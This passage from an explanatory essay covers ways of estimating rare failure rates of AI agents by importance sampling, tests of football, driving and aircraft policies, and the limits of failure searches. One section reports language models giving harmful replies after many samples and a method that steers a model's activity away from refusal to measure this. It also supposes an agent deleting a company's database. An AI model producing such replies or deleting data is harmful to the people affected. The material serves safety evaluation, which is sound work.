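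where C is 1 if the agent failed in that trial and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is right on average for any choice of Q that gives every start from which the agent can fail some chance of selection. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

For example, suppose that 0.1% of starts are hard, and that an agent fails from 10% of the hard starts and never from the others. Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. A tester runs 1,000 trials, half of them on hard starts. Each hard start then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of the 500 hard trials end in failure, so the estimate is

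p̂ = 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is the true rate. Without the weights, 50 failures in 1,000 trials would suggest a rate of 5%. The typical error of the weighted estimate is about 14%, and random testing would need more than 500,000 trials to do as well.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the most accurate choice of Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x). If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, the tester should draw that one ten times as often. Their program draws each start with the probability it has in use, then keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f(x). It simulates only the starts it keeps.

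An estimate counted as good if it was within a factor of three of the true rate, which was measured separately with millions of random episodes. Getting a good estimate 95% of the time took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it in the driving test, and 15,000 with it and 510,000 without it in the humanoid test. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate must account for every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, while a search can stop after one failure of any kind.

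The estimates also help developers choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. After 500,000 random episodes divided among them, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so they couldn't tell which of these was best. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked from random tests. The failure rate had gone up and down during training, so the last version wasn't the most reliable.

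The same correction cannot be applied to MADRID's archive because the weights require P(x), and nobody has worked out how often each arrangement of players comes up in TiZero's matches. The archive also leaves out most of the trials. MADRID uses saved versions of TiZero only as reference policies. To follow Uesato and colleagues, a tester would instead have the saved versions play from positions recorded in real matches, train a predictor on which positions lead them to concede goals, and use it to choose which recorded positions to test TiZero on.

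### What the estimate takes for granted

A failure rate applies only to the distribution of scenarios it was measured on. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from successful runs by another trained agent, so their rate measures how often the humanoid falls from poses like those. The rate could be much higher for a robot that somebody has just pushed. The driving tracks were randomly generated and had no other cars on them, so the driving failure rate doesn't cover traffic.

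The method also relies on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its weaker versions did. This is less likely after developers have fixed the failures they know about, since the remaining ones may be different.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example also fails once in every 10,000 ordinary starts. The true failure rate is then about 0.0002, twice what it was. The tester runs only 500 trials on ordinary starts, and in 95% of such tests none of them ends in failure, so the estimate stays at about 0.0001. In the other 5%, there is usually one failure from an ordinary start, and its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 0.0021. The average over many tests is correct, but 95% of them give about half the true rate, and the tester couldn't tell from the results of one such test that its estimate was too low.

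Methods that adjust Q as they go can make this mistake too. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a mathematical test case with three separate failure regions, and notes that such methods easily miss the third and so misestimate the failure probability. A common safeguard, used in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), is to mix in a fixed share of ordinary random trials. If a tenth of the trials are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate. But the ordinary trials can still miss a very rare kind of failure.

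Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the failures well, because otherwise the estimates would have varied widely. They could also compare the estimates with the results of up to 20 million random episodes. A tester who needs this method because random testing would take too many episodes can't make that comparison.

### Driving and aircraft

To estimate a crash rate for a car in traffic, a tester needs to know how other drivers behave, including how often they make dangerous mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, using simulated drivers that follow patterns from recorded traffic. The recordings contain very few crashes, so they gave each driver a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted the rates of different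 errors until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in records from Michigan. Because of the adjustments, this close match isn't independent evidence that the simulation is realistic.

The program repeatedly identifies the vehicle most likely to hit the car under test and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. It weights every step to correct for this. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. In the same laps, they found a bug that sometimes left the car stuck in a small roundabout, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

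The estimate excludes perception errors because the researchers gave the software the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. The program also classes manoeuvres as dangerous based on how a model of a human driver would cope with them. This model serves the same purpose as the weaker agents used by Uesato and colleagues, and has a similar drawback, because the program won't make a situation more common if people handle it easily, even if the software fails in it.

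Autoware crashes so often that random testing would also have worked, since finding 100 crashes would take only about 33,000 simulated miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would take about 33 million, so the method would save the most simulated driving on cars that safe. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a real track, and it passed all ten tests. Even if those tests were a random sample of such situations, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 25%.

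Aviation has used these methods for longer. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reviews the testing of systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers used nine months of radar tracks from across much of the United States to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. They use the model to simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, random testing takes billions of simulated encounters, so engineers use importance sampling. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data for such a model, and engineers have to rely on expert judgement.

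In an encounter or a drive, things can go wrong at any moment, whereas Uesato and colleagues chose only the starting conditions. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a network to choose a disturbance, such as a push, at every step of a simulation. The weight for the whole run is the product of the weights for all the steps:

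W = (d₁/q₁) · (d₂/q₂) · … · (d_T/q_T)

where d is the natural probability of the disturbance at that step, q is the probability with which the network chose it, and T is the number of steps. Small differences add up quickly in such a product. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the run has a weight of about 0.00003. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the estimate, so the network has to stay close to the ways in which failures would naturally happen. In four simulated systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than random testing and other forms of importance sampling.

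### Rare replies from language models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round their defences. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% drew at least one. Some of these may be mistakes by the model that judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless.

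To estimate such rare events with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal. They sample replies from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it, which they can do because a language model's probability of giving any particular reply can be calculated. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, used weaker agents only to decide where to test the finished one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, rewording a request in an innocent way could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

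Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to make the rare event more common, and penalized it for moving too far from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but not from a one-in-ten-million event.

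The models were small and the events were simple, such as whether a particular word or part of a word appears in the reply. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities. An event such as an agent deleting a company's database would be harder to study, because the training needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. If the score doesn't account for one way of deleting the database, the estimate may leave it out, even if the weights look stable.

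These two methods keep the prompt fixed, but a model's failure rate also depends on what people ask. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were spread very unevenly across the versions. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. Their program learns which values cause more errors, tests those values more often, and weights the results to correct for the uneven testing.

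In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing, but in most cases the reduction was less than tenfold, and there was almost none when a model's errors were spread widely over the versions. For problems on which a model never failed in a million trials, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million. This is higher than the 3 per million from the 3/n rule because they used a stricter confidence level of 99%. To save computing time, they drew answers repeatedly from a stored set of 16 to 40 per question, so strictly speaking the limit applies only to the stored answers.

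Developers may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be once millions of people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this from a small test without importance sampling. They estimate the probability that each test prompt draws a harmful reply, look at how this probability rises among the ten worst prompts, and extend the trend. They cite Uesato and colleagues as a forerunner.

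In an invented example, the worst 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of drawing a harmful reply, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by a third of its current value each time the group of prompts becomes ten times rarer. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then draw a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 prompts might not have produced any.

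Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. People who try many prompts and build on the ones that work, as Rainbow Teaming does, will soon draw from a different distribution.

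## What follows when the search finds no more failures?

Suppose TiZero's developers repair every weakness that MADRID found, run the search again, and find no position where another policy reliably does better. TiZero may now be sound. But a search that varied the wrong things, discarded some of the failures it found, or stopped too early would give the same result.

### Why a search can come back empty

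If a team is sound, the search will find no failures, but an empty result shows that the team is sound only as far as the test can measure. For MADRID, it means that none of the 51 reference policies did better than TiZero within 13 seconds. An empty result also puts no upper limit on the failure rate, whereas n passes on positions drawn at random from real matches would put the rate below about 3/n.

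The failures may also lie outside what the tester varied. MADRID changes only where the players and the ball start. TiZero always plays against itself, its saved versions or the three bots, so the search can't show how TiZero copes with an unfamiliar style, such as a team that keeps all ten players behind the ball. Every scenario also begins at the start of a game, when nobody is tired, so the search would miss any failure that appears only late in a match, when constant sprinting has exhausted TiZero's defenders.

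A coarse descriptor can hide failures that the search found. MADRID keeps one position for each ball location and reference policy. If TiZero makes an offside pass in one position and a bad shot in another, and the ball starts in the same cell both times, the archive keeps only the position with the higher regret for each reference policy. Once the cells hold high-regret positions, MADRID records a new kind of mistake only if its regret is higher than that of the position already in its cell.

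The search may have tried too few positions. If one position in a million reveals a weakness, a random sample of 20,000 has only a 2% chance of including such a position. A search that builds on earlier results can do better, but only if positions near the weakness also score above average and so guide the search towards it.

Finally, the search algorithm may be weak. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with a purely random search, and a tester who had run only the random search could easily have concluded that TiZero had little to fix.

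### Comparing searches on the same policy

Software testers compare search algorithms by giving each one the same policy and the same number of tests. The more sophisticated method doesn't always do better. MDPFuzz, a program published in 2022, alters starting states and keeps those that lower the policy's reward or lead to an unfamiliar sequence of events. Its developers reported that looking for unfamiliar sequences helped it find more failures.

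Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rewrote the program and ran it for 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. A simpler version that ignored unfamiliarity found at least as many failures in every task, and 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance. They also found bugs in the original code. In one task, it stored a run's final state instead of its initial state, so a later test could begin after the agent had already failed.

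Random testing did as well as both versions of the search in a spacecraft-landing task, where the policy failed from about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb then tried 4 million evenly spaced starts and found the failures concentrated in certain areas. A good search should have been able to exploit this, so the tie suggests a weakness in the searches.

Searches guided by reward are poorly suited to testing good policies, as Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) explain in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, every success earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from an easy success. MADRID has a similar problem, because a position where nobody scores has a regret of 0 however close TiZero came to conceding. Lin, Meng and Zheng instead begin with situations that are inherently hard, such as a high starting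 speed, and spread the other tests evenly. This cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

### What counts as a distinct failure?

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) compared two search tools by the number of distinct failures they found. The older tool, INDAGO, trains a failure predictor much as Uesato and colleagues did, then evolves scenarios to raise the predicted probability of failure. The new tool, INDAGO-Nexus, also rewards scenarios for differing from those it has already selected. Both tools run only the selected scenarios in the simulator.

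Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO and INDAGO-Nexus 50 times each on three tasks. They grouped the agent's failed runs into clusters by how the car or robot moved, and counted each cluster as one distinct failure. In the parking task, INDAGO found more failures in total than INDAGO-Nexus (a median of 14.5 against 10) but fewer distinct ones (5 against 7). In the driving task, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 distinct failures and INDAGO found 3. In the walking humanoid task, each tool found only 1.

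The advantage of INDAGO-Nexus depended on its settings. In the parking task, versions that selected the scenario with the highest predicted probability of failure found only 3 or 4 distinct failures, fewer than INDAGO. Versions that balanced this probability against variety did better.

The counts also depend on the clustering. Bartlett and colleagues allowed an extra cluster only if it improved a standard measure of separation by at least 20%, and a lower threshold could have produced more "distinct" failures from the same runs. They recorded only the humanoid's vertical movement, so a fall to the left and a fall to the right can look identical. This may help explain why neither tool found more than one kind of failure.

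MADRID's results can be counted as up to 8,160 stored positions, 160 ball locations or eleven weaknesses. Developers would most like to know how many separate repairs they need to make, but none of these numbers measures that directly.

### Replacing most simulator runs with a learned model

DreamTest, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to predict failures more accurately. INDAGO learns only from the settings and the result of each training episode, whereas DreamTest learns from every step. Its model predicts the agent's next action, how the environment will respond, and whether the episode will end in failure. For a new scenario, the model generates several imagined runs without using the simulator and gives each a score:

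score = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + e_T f_T

where eₜ is the probability that the run ends at step t and fₜ is the predicted probability of failure if it does. In an invented example, a car has a 20% chance of ending its run at a sharp bend, where the predicted probability of failure is 0.9, and an 80% chance of reaching the end of the road, where it is 0.1. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. DreamTest averages the scores of the imagined runs.

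Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest and several older predictors with three search algorithms. Each combination proposed 50 scenarios, and the simulator ran each scenario once. A failure counted as novel if its settings, compared to four decimal places, matched no failure in the training records. The best combinations averaged the predictions of ten models. The table shows their average number of novel failures over ten repetitions.

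| Task | DreamTest | Best older predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. In the parking task, 50 random layouts produced an average of 0.5 novel failures. INDAGO-Nexus produced 5.7, about the same as the 5.4 from a simpler genetic search with a single predictor of the same type. In the earlier comparison, INDAGO-Nexus had the advantage in variety, which a count of novel failures doesn't measure.

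Matching to four decimal places is a weak test of novelty, because moving a car by a thousandth of a metre makes a "new" scenario. Xu and colleagues therefore also clustered the failures by behaviour and repeated the comparison for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. When the methods ranked randomly generated roads in the driving task, several older predictors covered more clusters than DreamTest if there were few clusters, while DreamTest covered more if there were many, so reporting only one number of clusters could have favoured either side.

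A lack of new failures can be misleading, as one of DreamTest's searches shows. In the driving task, a genetic search that started from recorded failures made the agent fail in 36.8 of 50 runs on average, but 33 of these were exact repeats of known failures. The other 3.8 fell into about one cluster. When the same model ranked 3,000 fresh roads, the top 50 produced 12.2 novel failures in about five clusters. A tester who saw only the genetic search might have thought that only one kind of failure remained to be found.

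### False alarms and misses

A learned model can predict false failures and miss real ones. Even in the humanoid task, more than half of the 50 scenarios that DreamTest proposed did not produce a novel failure. Testers discover the false alarms when they run the proposed scenarios in the simulator, but they don't run the scenarios that the model wrongly rates as safe. To estimate how many failures the model misses, they would also have to simulate a random sample of low-scoring scenarios.

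The training records are another source of error because they come from earlier versions of the agent. When Xu and colleagues re-ran recorded parking layouts with the finished agent, it succeeded in 71 layouts where an earlier version had failed, roughly 60% of the recorded failures they re-ran. It also failed in 20 where an earlier version had succeeded.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven learned models that generate what a robot would see as it acts. It used 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a robot's success rate in an ordinary simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points, and ran the same policies inside the learned models. In 95% of the 420 comparisons, the learned model understated the difference. Even a model with purely random errors would tend to understate differences that were selected for being large, but these models' errors were often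 severe.

In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut the success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. In four of the seven models, the success rate rose instead, so they must have generated failures at −60° and successes at −80° that didn't happen in the simulator. Chance explains little of this, because repeating the tests in the ordinary simulator reproduced the direction of the change in at least 95% of cases.

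An ordinary simulator can also produce both kinds of error when it is used in place of a real road or robot. MADRID avoids this problem because it tests TiZero in the game TiZero plays.

### When the archive stops changing

In *From Admission to Retention*, published in November, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) show why new archive entries are a poor measure of a search's progress. A lack of new entries therefore doesn't reliably show that the search is nearly complete. They studied an archive without a grid, in which every solution competes for a limited number of places and can lose its place at any time. They tested it on a simulated arm and two walking robots, not on failure scenarios.

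The searches ran for 10,000 generations, with 256 new solutions per generation. Solutions whose parents had few ancestors were more likely to enter the archive, but those whose parents had many were more likely to still be there 1,000 generations later. When many new solutions enter the archive in a short time, few of them may therefore last.

Calamita and colleagues then tried choosing parents according to such traits, but none of their rules beat choosing at random. A strong preference for high-scoring parents cut the combined measure of quality and variety by 44% with 1,024 places in the archive and by 64% with 4,096. The best scores hardly changed, but the search covered a much narrower range of solutions. A failure search with this preference would keep returning to the worst known failures and miss other kinds.

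### Planting faults for the search to find

A direct way to check a search is to give it a policy with a known fault. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) did this with faults based on real programming mistakes, such as stopping training too early or giving too little weight to later rewards. They trained ten normal agents and ten faulty counterparts for each fault. A set of tests counted as detecting a fault in an agent if the agent failed significantly more often than its normal counterpart.

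They compared two ways of choosing tests. The weak method ran a normal agent from 200 random starts and kept the 50 it handled best. The strong method used a failure predictor, as Uesato and colleagues had done, to choose 100 difficult starts. The table shows the average detection rates for the two training algorithms used on each task.

| Task | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 66% and 45% | 71% and 55% |
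| Landing a spacecraft | 8% and 31% | 73% and 77% |
| Parking | 20% and 3% | 95% and 53% |
| Humanoid | 0% and 5% | 17% and 10% |

Detection rates like these show how much an empty result is worth. If P is the probability of a fault before the search and d is the probability that the search would detect it, then after an empty search the probability is

P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + 1 − P]

Suppose the probability of a fault before the search, P, is 50%. If the chance of finding an existing fault, d, is 95%, as in the best parking result, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault to about 5%. If d is 10%, as in the worst humanoid result, the probability falls only to 47%.

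This calculation assumes that a real fault would be as easy to detect as the planted ones. Mistakes in training often make an agent worse in many situations, whereas a strong football team's remaining faults may affect only a few. Detection also depends on the type of test. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) detected some planted faults only when they tested agents in a different environment from the one used in training.

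A better check for MADRID would be to deliberately add faults that appear only in rare situations. TiZero's developers could make a copy of TiZero that shoots at its own goal whenever the ball is in a certain small area and two opponents are close, then ask somebody who doesn't know about the fault to run the search. Repeating this with smaller and smaller areas would show how rare a fault MADRID can find. No such experiment seems to have been published.

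### Running a second, different search

Comparing the results of two searches can also help estimate how many kinds of mistake neither found. In an invented example, one search finds ten kinds, another finds eight, and four appear in both lists. The second search found four of the first search's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the kinds that exist, there are about 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two searches together found 14, so neither found about six.

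Testers can estimate the total number of failures by running two searches and counting the failures that both find. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, both searches tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

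Repeating one algorithm with a new random seed is a weaker check than running a different algorithm, because both runs tend to miss the same failures. Even so, RAID's two runs on the hockey goalkeeper found some different strategies. Mazouni and Gotlieb compared different methods, and in the aircraft task each seemed to find some failures that the others missed. After a repair, at least one search should adapt to the new policy, since the defended Go programs resisted old attacks but lost to new ones.

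### Deciding in advance when to stop

Testers who decide when to stop after seeing the results can stop after a run of tests without failures and report that the search found nothing more. Fixing the budget beforehand prevents this. Xu and colleagues allowed every method 50 simulator runs, and Mazouni and Gotlieb allowed 5,000 tests. The original MDPFuzz comparison used a twelve-hour limit, so the number of tests depended on the computer's speed. Planted faults are most informative when the search for them has the same budget as the real search.

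The test budget still has to be large enough. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks when it is safe to stop testing a program that has shown no bugs. *STADS* (2018) partly answers this by treating program behaviours like species and estimating the probability that the next test will reveal a new one. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 random football positions produce 30 kinds of play, five of them only once, the next random position has about a 0.5% chance of showing a new kind.

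This estimate assumes the tester keeps drawing positions the same way, but MADRID does not. It also measures the chance of seeing new behaviour, not how harmful that behaviour might be.

### Checking every scenario in a small set

If the set of scenarios is small enough, a tester may be able to try nearly all of them. The 4 million spacecraft landings come close to covering such a set. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the landscape and all random events, so each scenario consisted of two numbers, the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start. They could then map where the policy failed.

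Even if all 4 million landings had succeeded, they would not have proved the policy safe from every start in the range. Lin, Meng and Zheng found that some failures form blocks while others are isolated points, which can fall between the starts on a grid. A proof must also cover the starts between grid points. One approach is to calculate limits on a neural network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. This is much easier for one decision than for a full run, because each action changes what the network observes next.

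Even a coarse check of every starting position is impractical in football. With only two possible values for each of the 42 coordinates, there would be about 4.4 trillion positions. At the speed Kurach and colleagues measured on one machine, playing a 128-step match from each would take about 11,000 years, not counting the time to run the policies.
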